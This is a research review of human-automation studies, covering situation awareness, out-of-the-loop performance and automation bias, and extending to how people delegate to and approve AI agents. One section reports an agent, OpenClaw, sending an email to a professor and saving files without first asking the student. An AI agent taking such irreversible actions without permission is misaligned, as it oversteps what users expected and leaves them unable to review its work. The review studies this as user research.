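Freezing a simulation to ask people what is happening in it tests what they know, whereas a questionnaire measures only how aware they feel. But some moments are easier to describe than others, which can distort a comparison between modes of automation. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) had 16 employees of Idaho National Laboratory run a simulated chemical plant, keeping seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within limits. On each of four days, everyone worked for 20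 minutes in each of four modes: by hand, with an aid that proposed corrections for approval, with their own choice of which sections to automate, and with full automation. The simulation froze three times in each run.

For one question, people had to say which of the seven readings were out of range. They averaged 6.83 out of 7 under manual control and about 6.95 in the other modes. The manual score may be lower because more readings went out of range in that mode, and it is easy to answer "none" when nothing is wrong. On another question, about what had happened in the previous three minutes, people scored 5.81 out of 6 under manual control and 5.73 in automatic mode.

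Le Blanc and colleagues conclude that more automation led to poorer awareness, but the evidence is thin. With more automation, scores were 0.08 points lower on one question and higher on the other. Nearly everyone scored close to the maximum on both, and neither question was about what would happen next.

### Out of the loop

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) provides the clearest early evidence that automation affects awareness. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that helps with decisions, and had varying degrees of control over the decisions. When the system failed, they took longer to decide, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. People who kept more control lost less awareness.

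Endsley and Kiris considered several reasons why awareness might fall: people may watch less carefully, automation may change the feedback they get, or they may take information in passively instead of working with it. They thought the last was the most likely cause. An operator who sets the pump's speed has to work out what the tank needs, while one who watches the controller only has to check that nothing looks wrong.

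There is also evidence that people watch automation less carefully, particularly when they have other work. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people monitored a simulated aircraft's systems for faults. They detected over 70 per cent of faults when monitoring by hand. When automation did the monitoring and they had two other tasks, they detected far fewer of the faults it missed. The drop did not occur when supervising the automation was their only task.

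People do not necessarily use the time that automation frees to watch the system. In a simulator study that Gouraud and colleagues cite, pilots who did not need to operate the controls thought more about unrelated matters at higher levels of automation, instead of planning the flight ahead. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, concludes that drivers who take up other tasks have worse situation awareness with either kind of automation than in manual driving.

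### Choosing an action and carrying it out

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that whether awareness fell depended on which part of a task the machine took over, which suggests that passive watching is not the whole problem. They divided a control task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and gave different combinations of these jobs to the person and the computer. Thirty people worked at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times.

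People had higher awareness and lower workload when the computer selected the option, although performance improved only slightly. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the action, but only while everything worked. After a failure, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone.

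At the pumping station, a controller that recommends a speed for the operator to set might therefore do less harm than one that sets whatever speed the operator picks. The operator may have more time to look at the tank when the controller works out the speed, and setting it by hand keeps them in practice and familiar with how quickly the pump responds. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish either. It does show that an operator can have good awareness without being well prepared to take over.

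How long people spend in automatic control may matter less for their awareness than which jobs the machine does. In the thesis *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people worked with automation for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100 per cent of the task. This share had little effect on awareness or performance compared with the level of automation, but it was the main influence on workload. The experiment set the schedule in advance, so nobody stayed in automatic control by choice or because they failed to reconsider it.

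### Checking without seeing

An operator may also look at the right information and still miss what is wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch studied this using a simulated spacecraft life-support system (*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 2012).

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students diagnosed faults and kept the cabin's atmosphere within limits during repairs. One group worked by hand throughout. The others worked through five 40-minute blocks, the first and last by hand and the middle three with an aid. Depending on the group, the aid only diagnosed the fault, also recommended actions, or carried out the actions once the student confirmed. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check each diagnosis. The aid was right 18 times in a row, then wrong at the end of the fourth block.

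| What the aid did | Average time to the correct repair order | Average time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Also recommended actions | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried them out | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

Only one of the 14 students working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault. The most automated aid gave the best results while it worked, and its users were no more likely than the others to accept the wrong diagnosis. But with 14 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a considerable difference.

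The students had to click on each reading to see it, which left a record of what they checked. While the aid was right, they opened an average of 93.5 per cent of the readings needed to confirm its diagnoses. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, but those who missed it spent no more time than before.

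When everyone returned to manual control, the students who had used the less automated aids kept the oxygen in range better than in the first block, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs did slightly worse. All the groups that had used an aid diagnosed faults faster, so the problem was in carrying out the work, as in Endsley and Kaber's experiment. Manzey and colleagues note that Endsley and Kiris also found the largest loss in people with a similar aid, which needed only their consent. The evidence from the life-support system is modest, because the difference came from a test that combined the two less automated groups.

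In the second experiment, 88 other students used the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters asked what the student had checked and what the readings showed. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had skipped necessary checks, four had opened all the readings but could not report them correctly, and one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

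Manzey and colleagues interpret the four cases as looking without seeing. Memory errors could also explain some of them. Three of the four students said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which is what the wrong diagnosis implied. They might have seen the low value, accepted the diagnosis and then remembered the value that fitted it. Asking about the readings before the students made their decision would help distinguish the two explanations.

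Half of the students had seen the aid fail once at the start of the session. Two of those 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. Students who had seen the early failure slowly regained trust while the aid worked properly, but they continued to open more of the necessary readings than the others did (97.4 per cent, against 92.0).

A longer run of good advice didn't make students more likely to accept the error. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted it after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20. These sessions lasted at most two hours, so they can't show what months of reliable automation would do.

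### When trained operators use automation

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a meta-analysis that several of them had worked on. It combined 18 studies of the degree of automation (DOA), which increases as a machine does more of a job or takes over later parts of it, such as acting. A higher degree of automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with lower situation awareness and worse performance after the automation failed. They call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

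The evidence on awareness was less certain. Of the 11 studies with usable data, five linked more automation to lower awareness, four found no relation, and two, including Endsley and Kaber's, found the reverse. The average rank correlation was −0.29, where −1 would mean that awareness fell with every increase in automation. If there were no relation, the probability of a result at least this strong would be about 0.05 on a one-sided test, or about 0.10 on a two-sided test, which allows for automation improving awareness. The analysis also counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of low awareness, so not all the evidence came from asking people what they knew.

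Most participants in those studies were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. The operators used a computerised procedure system at several degrees of automation. According to Wickens and colleagues, performance after a failure did not get significantly worse with more automation, and measured awareness improved.

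Wickens and colleagues object that a valve in the plant failed, not the procedure system, and that a working aid might well help operators deal with a broken valve. They also point out that the study measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, a question they could answer from general knowledge without knowing the current values. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

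The first objection is persuasive because a broken valve does not test whether people can cope without the aid. But the reply does not show that the lumberjack effect occurs among experts, and Wickens and colleagues call this an open issue. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. A pumping station lies between the student experiments and a nuclear control room, so it is hard to say how large the effect would be there.

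### What manual control costs

Keeping the pump in manual control might preserve the operator's skill, but it takes effort. In the life-support experiment, students with the most automated aid had the largest drop in workload ratings, and the largest rise when they had to work by hand again. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute. Those with the most automated aid remembered this more often as soon as they got the aid, while the group working by hand hardly improved. An operator who keeps manual control may therefore neglect other duties.

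Participants in Le Blanc and colleagues' study likewise reported the highest workload when working by hand and the lowest in automatic mode. The size of this difference depends on the task. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies have found about the same workload in partly automated driving as in manual driving.

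Le Blanc and colleagues also recorded how many seconds in a minute at least one reading was out of range:

| Mode | Minute before a planned change | Minute after production resumed | Minute after a pump fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Approving corrections | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Choosing what to automate | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

Automatic control was better in normal operation and worse after a fault. Lower awareness may not explain all of the difference after a fault, because operators in automatic mode also had to switch the pump to manual before they could adjust it.

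A rough calculation shows how common faults would have to be for manual control to pay. Let p be the share of minutes that follow a fault, and take the minute before a planned change as normal running. Manual control costs 5.9 − 0.2 = 5.7 extra seconds out of range in a normal minute, and saves 16.7 − 5.8 = 10.9 seconds in a minute after a fault. It keeps the plant in range for longer only if

10.9p > 5.7(1 − p), which means p > 0.34.

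For manual control to be worthwhile, about one minute in three would have to follow a fault. This calculation counts every second out of range as equally harmful and leaves out anything that happens after the first minute. If a missed fault can destroy the pump, manual control might be worthwhile even when faults are rare. Still, automation can be the right choice even if it leaves a person somewhat less able to respond to failures.

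### How the first choice could reduce the chance of a second

Together, these findings suggest a feedback loop. An operator who hands over the task at the start sees less of it, and so is less likely to notice when the controller begins to fail. An operator who doesn't notice has no reason to reconsider, and so sees even less of the task. The operator also gets no information about how well manual control would be working, which is the loss of information in Gao and Lee's model.

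Gouraud and colleagues discuss a similar idea from research on mind wandering. A person whose attention drifts understands the situation less well, so the situation holds their attention less, and they drift further. Manzey and colleagues propose that good advice raises trust, which reduces checking, and that people check even less when skipping checks has no bad consequences. In their second experiment, trust rose while the aid was right, but students did not open significantly fewer of the necessary readings as the blocks went on.

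Researchers have measured some links in this loop and not others:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People choose automation early and leave it on | Some experiments show one or both, but few record when people decided |
| Under automation, people look less at the original readings | Eye-movement studies that Gouraud and colleagues cite support this |
| People then know less about the situation | Results are mixed, and Manzey and colleagues found that some people looked without taking the information in |
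| People who know less respond more slowly to a failure | Endsley and Kiris found that the two went together, which does not prove cause |
| People therefore keep automation on when switching would help | None of these experiments tested this in people who had chosen automation and were free to leave it |

Even without the last link, some arithmetic shows how much the earlier ones could matter. Suppose an operator checks the tank every T minutes and has a probability q of recognising a fault at each check. If the fault starts at a random time, the average delay before the operator notices it is

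T/2 + T(1 − q)/q = T(1/q − 1/2).

An operator who checks every two minutes and recognises a fault at nine checks in ten will notice it about 1.2 minutes after it occurs, on average. Checking every ten minutes raises the average delay to about 6 minutes. If the operator also pays less attention at each check and recognises the fault only half the time, the average delay rises to 15 minutes.

In the earlier example of a 20-minute task, switching modes was no longer worthwhile after minute 14. If a fault began at minute 5, an operator who took 6 minutes to notice it would know by minute 11, early enough to benefit from switching. An operator who took 15 minutes would notice only as the task ended. Slow detection alone could therefore keep an operator in the first mode, even without any attachment to that choice.

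A loud alarm or an obvious failure can interrupt the loop. Endsley and Kaber found that awareness improved when the computer selected the option, which suggests that some kinds of delegation could make people more likely to notice a problem.

### People who chose automation and people who received it

The main gap in this evidence is that the experiments assigned the level of automation instead of letting participants choose it. Random assignment can show how automation affects the average participant's awareness, but the effect may be different for people who would choose automation, since they may differ from those who wouldn't.

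People who choose automation could lose either less or more situation awareness than people who are given it. In Thropp and colleagues' screening questionnaire, people with poorer control of their attention wanted slightly more computer help. Such people might have low awareness even when working by hand, and would then have less to lose. But people who choose automation because they trust it may watch it less than people who were given it, and so lose more awareness.

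Invented scores show how far the answers could diverge. Suppose half of a group would choose automation and half would choose manual control, and that their awareness out of 100 would be:

| | Working by hand | Using automation |
|---|---|---|
| People who would choose automation | 70 | 65 |
| People who would choose manual control | 85 | 65 |

If people were randomly assigned a mode, scores would average 77.5 by hand and 65 with automation, a loss of 12.5 points. If everyone chose freely, the manual group would average 85 and the automation group 65, an apparent loss of 20 points. But the people who chose automation would have averaged 70 by hand, so automation would have lowered their scores by only 5 points.

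Le Blanc and colleagues came closest to directly testing how this choice affects situation awareness, with a mode that let people choose which sections of the plant to automate. In that mode, people scored 5.74 on recent events, the same as when they approved the computer's corrections, but the plant was out of range for longer after faults. However, everyone had to use this mode, and the averages combine people who may have delegated a lot with others who may have delegated little.

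A better experiment would ask all participants which mode they preferred before the task, then assign the mode at random. Comparing those who preferred automation and got it with those who preferred it but had to work by hand would show how automation affects the awareness of people who want it. To test whether choosing itself matters, the experimenter could give another group whichever mode they asked for.

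Testing the loop would also require letting people who had chosen automation leave it at any time. The experimenter would freeze the simulation shortly before a fault began and ask them about the tank. If the loop exists, people with lower awareness should take longer to switch to manual control than others who are equally good at the task by hand. Half of the participants should work without the freeze, because the questions may be enough to make an operator look at the tank.

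## Handing work to AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task of many steps by itself, reading files, running commands or sending messages. The operator at the pumping station might ask one to collect the month's tank readings, write the maintenance report and email it to head office. Before the agent starts, the operator writes its instructions and sets its permissions, which determine what it may do without asking. While it works, the operator can approve each action, watch and interrupt, or leave it alone. The operator can also check the report afterwards, but the agent may already have sent it.

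*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts these arrangements by the user's role. At one end, the user plans the work and the agent helps on request. At the other, the user can only read a log of the agent's activity and shut the agent down in an emergency. One step short of that, the agent consults the user only when it fails, reaches a risky point or needs approval, and the user can specify beforehand which actions require approval. Operators of the pasteurisation plant chose a mode, but they never had to set a rule in advance for when that choice would come back to them. With such a rule, someone can decide early and still reconsider often, if the rule produces enough questions and they think about the answers.

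### How fast beliefs and choices follow feedback

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how quickly people revise their opinion of one AI system that does several jobs. In the study, 240 American adults did three tasks in random order, with ten items in each: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning day trips and answering questions about pictures. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. For each item, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next item right.

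No participant handed over a task with many steps. Participants made a new choice for every item, as people did for each trial in See's plant, so the experiment shows how people's choices follow their beliefs but not whether they leave an agent running.

Before each task, people also said how far their estimate would move if the AI's next answer were right, and how far if it were wrong. From this the researchers worked out how firmly each person held their initial opinion, expressed as a number n of imaginary earlier answers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then changes an estimate m after the t-th answer by

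(f − m) / (n + t),

where f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. People revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula says (a slope of 0.52).

Suppose somebody expects the AI to be right 70 per cent of the time, with n = 10, and it then gets three of the ten grammar items right. The formula lowers the estimate to (7 + 3)/20, or 50 per cent. A person who moved half as far at every step would finish at 60 per cent, twice the AI's true accuracy. Some of this shortfall may come from the measurement, because n depends on people's guesses about a hypothetical answer. Random errors in those guesses would make the slope less than 1 even if everyone revised their estimates perfectly.

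People's choices followed their beliefs more loosely. Rating the AI's accuracy 10 points higher raised the odds of delegating the next item by about 21 per cent, with self-confidence held constant. Ten extra points of self-confidence lowered the odds by about 14 per cent when belief about the AI was held constant. On these figures, someone who delegates half of the time when they think the AI is 30 per cent accurate would delegate about 76 per cent of the time when they think it is 90 per cent accurate. As with Maehigashi and colleagues' curve, the average could change gradually even if some people switched completely once the AI seemed more accurate than they were.

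The first choice in each task is the closest thing in this experiment to an up-front decision, but the experiment provides little evidence about it. Self-confidence before the task did not significantly predict that choice, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in later trials.

### Does experience carry over to the next task?

People who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues interpret this as carryover, but people who are optimistic about AI in general would show the same pattern without any carryover, because they would give high estimates on every task. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the effect fell to 0.4 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.41).

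That comparison also has a weakness, because each person moved to a new task only twice. Someone who happened to start the second task hopeful would probably finish it a little more hopeful too, and their starting belief in the third task would then look low compared with their starting belief in the second. This pulls the estimate down and could hide real carryover.

The random order of the tasks provides a better test, because it is unrelated to anyone's general optimism. In an analysis that left out people's earlier beliefs, each 10 points of accuracy in the previous task raised the next starting belief by 0.9 points. Someone who had just done the picture task would therefore start about 5 points higher, out of 100, than someone who had just done the grammar task. This carryover from experience was modest, and it wasn't obviously a mistake, because an assistant that does badly at one job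 may well do badly at another. Biswas and colleagues, however, take a complete reset as the rational standard.

### Regret over an email

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students give whole tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can search and write files, run commands and send messages. The students knew chatbots well, but none had used a comparable agent. Everyone did the same five tasks in the same order and rated each on five-point scales:

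| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this when describing what had been most confusing or risky. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which a user accepts the quality of the agent's work but wishes it had not acted without permission. The reaction also appeared in the planning task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder.

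One student acknowledged having told the agent to send the email, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. An instruction to write and send an email covers any email the agent might produce, including some the student would never send. The student would know more after seeing the draft, so they had good reason to want to decide again before the agent sent it.

The evidence that students felt regret, as distinct from disappointment, is weaker. The email also got the lowest rating for success, and asking what was confusing or risky invites complaints. The students had to use the agent for every task, so their answers don't show who would have chosen to delegate or taken the work back. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the students were reacting to an action that reached another person and could not be undone, rather than to high stakes. They base this on the submission check,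 which had higher stakes but caused no such reaction. In that task, however, the agent only identified a file and left the submission to the student. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

Trust was back at 3.95 in the next task. If trust had the inertia that Gao and Lee describe, some of the loss should have remained. The students may have judged each kind of action separately, trusting the agent to compare job offers whatever they thought of its emails. But because the tasks came in a fixed order, nobody can tell whether trust in the later tasks would have been even higher without the email.

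### What people say they would delegate

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults to imagine that an AI system could do a task completely, and to say how much of it they would want the system to do. Each person considered nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. Participants wanted none of the task automated in 16 per cent of answers, all of it in 15 per cent and part of it in the rest. For mental health and emotional support, 32 per cent of answers were "none". Complete automation was most popular for communication, at 25 per cent of answers.

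These answers are compatible with the all-or-none use of automation in See's plant, although they look very different. They describe how people would divide a task, and a person can choose a division once and keep it for years. For example, an operator who always has the agent draft the report and then sends it personally has delegated only part of the job but never switches.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked how people would want the system to work, and emphasise that many wanted to keep a say in important decisions. But only 8.8 per cent of the written answers explicitly asked for the right to review, approve or decide. By contrast, nearly all the students who had just watched an agent send an email wanted it to ask first. The form of the question may help explain the difference, because the students were given an item about approval to rate, while the survey's respondents had to think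 of it themselves. Perhaps people also don't think about approval until an agent has acted without it, though this may matter less.

People who had already used AI for a task wanted slightly more of it automated, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Experience may have made them more willing, or those who were willing from the start may have been the first to try it.

### Approving without reading

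People's reports of what they actually did are better evidence of behaviour than their responses to imagined scenarios, although they may misremember or flatter themselves. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who used coding agents, which write and run programs. Fifty-nine per cent said they worked without an agent when they could do the task faster or more easily themselves, and 51 per cent said they did so when they wanted to understand the problem or practise a skill.

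The developers rated how much autonomy they gave the agent when they did delegate, for 11 kinds of work such as testing, planning and documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation in these ratings, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1 per cent. Developers therefore seem to have a general habit of giving agents more or less autonomy, as John Lee's operators brought a personal bias to the plant. This habit is far from a fixed policy, since the remaining 70 per cent of the variation includes each developer's exceptions as well as measurement error.

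Fifty-seven per cent of the developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than they asked for. Users can rarely foresee such problems when they set the permissions.

Developers were less careful about approving the agent's actions. Of all those surveyed, 64 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, as did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave the agent more autonomy also tended to scrutinise its actions less before approving them. A request for approval is supposed to let people reconsider the decision, but someone who approves everything has in effect decided in advance, like the people who acted on nearly every alarm.

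Approving quickly can still be sensible. Let q be the probability that an action is harmful, d the probability that a careful reader would notice, H the time that the harm would cost and r the time it takes to read the request. Careful reading pays only if

qdH > r.

Suppose that reading a request takes 20 seconds, one action in 500 is harmful and a careful reader catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones. Reading every request is then worthwhile only if a harmful action is as bad as losing more than 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours. A bad edit that takes a minute to undo is much less serious than that, but a deleted database could be much worse. A sensible user would therefore approve most actions quickly and read a few kinds with care. The developers did this to some extent. While 36 per cent often approved access to the internet or other outside services without close review,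 21 per cent did so when the agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files, which can do lasting damage.

*Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent that would take over part of this decision. It uses a record of the user's approvals, rejections and corrections to work out when to ask. Its designers had not yet tested it in a user study. The agent might treat approvals given without reading as evidence of trust, and then ask less often when users were already paying the least attention.

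### Permissions and interruptions over time

Usage records don't depend on what people remember. Anthropic compared newer and more experienced users of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to the technology news site The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users, where a turn is one instruction from the user and the work that follows.

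These figures suggest that people change their settings as they gain experience and keep paying attention to the agent. Automatic approval becomes more common with experience, which would not happen if everyone kept their first settings. Interruptions do not become rarer, as they should if people turned on automatic approval because they had stopped paying attention.

Neither argument is conclusive. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), which carries Anthropic's text, describes the shift to automatic approval as gradual and suggests that trust builds steadily. It adds that some users may instead be adjusting the product to their preferences. Someone who took a month to turn on automatic approval may have wanted it from the start.

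The most experienced users are also the ones who kept using the product. Suppose that 20 per cent of beginners always approve automatically and the rest never do. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely as the second to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40 per cent of the users who get there, even though nobody has changed their habits. The real difference in how long people stay is probably smaller, but it could explain part of the rise in automatic approval.

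The rise in interruptions may be partly due to a change in how users stop bad actions. A user who approves each action can refuse permission, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. A researcher would have to count refusals and interruptions together to find out whether experienced users step in more often overall.

Interruptions are uncommon. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions. If every turn is equally and independently likely to be interrupted, a user who interrupts 5 per cent of turns will interrupt at least once in 19 per cent of four-turn sessions. For a user who interrupts 9 per cent of turns, this rises to 31 per cent. Even an experienced user would therefore not interrupt the agent at all in most sessions.

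The averages do not show when users turned on automatic approval within a session, or whether they turned it off after something went wrong. To find out, a researcher would need a record of each user's permission changes. To test whether users failed to switch when it would have helped them, the researcher would also need to estimate what they lost by leaving the settings alone. Anthropic could learn more about the effect of the default by randomly assigning new users to different starting permissions and tracking how long the groups' settings differed.

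### Checking the work later

At the pumping station, a fault does damage until somebody notices it. An agent's mistakes are often harmless while they remain in a draft or a file, so it is more reasonable to leave the agent alone. Suppose an agent works for L minutes and has a probability p of making a mistake, at a random moment, that spoils the rest of the run. If the user looks only at the end, a mistake wastes half of the run on average, so the expected waste is pL/2. For a 20-minute run with p at 0.3, that is three minutes of the agent's time, while watching throughout would take 20 minutes of the user's time.

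This calculation assumes that the user can recognise a mistake afterwards and undo it. In Wu and colleagues' study, 55 per cent of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51 per cent had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Some actions also leave no trace in the finished work. An agent that reads a file of passwords may produce the same program as one that doesn't. Only 20 per cent of the developers said they logged or audited the agent's actions. The older research on people who lose track of what automation is doing applies most directly to these hidden or irreversible actions.

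Users also can't tell from a finished piece of work how well the other mode would have gone. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster, although they had taken 19 per cent longer. Newer tools may well save time, but users could overestimate or underestimate the difference.

### Changing the instructions

Operators of the pasteurisation plant who disliked what a controller was doing could leave it on or take over. An agent's user can also rewrite the instructions, narrow the permissions or start again. Anthropic used an AI model to identify the decisions in each session, and attributed to the user about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. If a user redirects the agent four times without ever taking over the work, a researcher could count four switches or none, depending on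 how they define a switch.

Restarting a session may help people reconsider the permissions they give an agent. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 37 per cent of developers often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. A restart prompts people to choose again, as each new trial did for See's operators. If people change permissions more often just after a restart than mid-session, they probably keep their settings partly because they are reluctant to think about the choice.

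### Users who cannot do the task by hand

Most of the older experiments trained people in manual control before giving them a choice, but many people who use coding agents have never learned to program. In Anthropic's records, 26 per cent of sessions by people outside software occupations were verified successes, compared with 30 per cent for people in software occupations. A session counted as a verified success if an AI model judged that the user had achieved their aim and also found firm evidence, such as passing tests.

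Knowledge of the subject mattered more when things went wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 per cent of those with apparent novices failed with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of the others. An AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so one judgement may have influenced the other. The difference is still plausible, because someone who doesn't understand the problem will find it harder to tell the agent what to do differently.

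For these users, low self-confidence may be an accurate judgement rather than a bias towards automation. Someone who cannot write the program can only try another tool, ask another person or give up. Persisting with an agent that is doing badly could be their best choice, whereas an experienced programmer who did the same might have finished sooner by hand. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know what each person could have done without the agent.

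## Attempts to change the decision

A supervisor who thinks a pump operator chooses badly could tell the operator how well the controller is doing, train them to use it, or prompt them now and then to choose again. The station could also let the system change modes by itself. Experimenters have tried all of these and mostly judged the results by how much people then used the automation.

Total use is a poor measure of whether a decision improved. Suppose the controller is better for the first 12 minutes of a 20-minute task, and manual control is better for the last 8. One operator uses the controller from the start until minute 12, and another uses it from minute 8 to the end. Both use it 60 per cent of the time, but the first is in the better mode throughout, while the second is in it for only 4 minutes. An intervention that raised use from 40 to 60 per cent could have produced either result.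 To show that an intervention improves people's timing, an experimenter has to change which mode is better during the task and see whether people then switch.

### Telling people how they and the aid did

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base. Each photograph appeared for three-quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier in camouflage. The students said whether they had seen a soldier and how sure they were. They then saw the answer of a "contrast detector", a computer aid that had supposedly scanned the same photograph.

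After the last photograph, some students were told how many errors they and the aid had made. All the students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's. They would receive 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten random trials. Of those told that the aid had made far fewer errors than they had, 81 per cent chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite a 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues, in which 67 per cent of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

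These rates of disuse are high, but the students gave up very little money by relying on themselves. Over ten trials, a student who had made 40 errors in 200 photographs would average 8 correct answers, worth $4.00, while an aid that had made 20 errors would average 9, worth $4.50. If their errors are unrelated, the student will do at least as well as the aid about 38 per cent of the time. A student who chose to be paid for their own work may therefore have fully understood the figures and accepted an expected loss of 50 cents.

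In one experiment, 23 per cent of the students who relied on themselves rather than the aid wrote that they trusted it less than themselves, which may have been a misjudgement. Others felt that they should be paid for what they had done, a reason given by about 17 per cent of those with an automated aid and 44 per cent of those whose aid was another person. When the aid had made about as many errors as the student, 71 per cent explained, correctly, that using it would not earn them more. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that these students kept to their own answers because doing so gave them an illusion of control, but since they had nothing to gain either way, a slight preference for their own work would be enough to explain the choice.

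In a further experiment in 2000, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found that students disused the aid less when given more feedback about its superior performance, whether after each photograph, at the end, or both. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) report three experiments on a visual detection task, with nearly 275 students, in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*.

However, the feedback in the 2000 experiment always favoured the aid, so anything that made students more willing to use the aid would have reduced disuse, even if it didn't help them judge which option was better. Giving half of the students an aid that performed worse than they did would have let the experimenters distinguish better judgement from greater willingness, because good feedback should make that half use the aid less. The students also made only one choice, after seeing all the photographs, so the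 experiment can't show whether feedback would lead anyone to switch during a task, or whether its effect would last. The informative sound in See's plant came closer to the standard, because operators heard it while the faults were growing.

### Showing the aid's answer first

The students' disuse may also have depended on when they saw the aid's answers. In a companion experiment, the aid answered before the student did, and it was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. The students were wrong on 27 per cent of the photographs that the aid got wrong, and on 13 per cent of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that students who see the aid's answer first are more likely to misuse it than to disuse it.

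The two percentages don't establish this, because anyone the aid influences will do worse when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a student working alone would be wrong on 20 per cent of the photographs. If bad advice raised this to 27 per cent and good advice lowered it to 13, both would have changed the student's error rate by the same amount. To find out which error was more common, the experimenters would need to know how the students did without the aid.

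Showing the answer first may make people rely on an aid more but, more worryingly, these students relied on the 60 per cent reliable aid about as readily as on the 90 per cent reliable one. They heard about the aid's reliability at the start, and Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that reliability might have mattered more if the students had received feedback after every trial.

### Knowing which option is better and choosing the other

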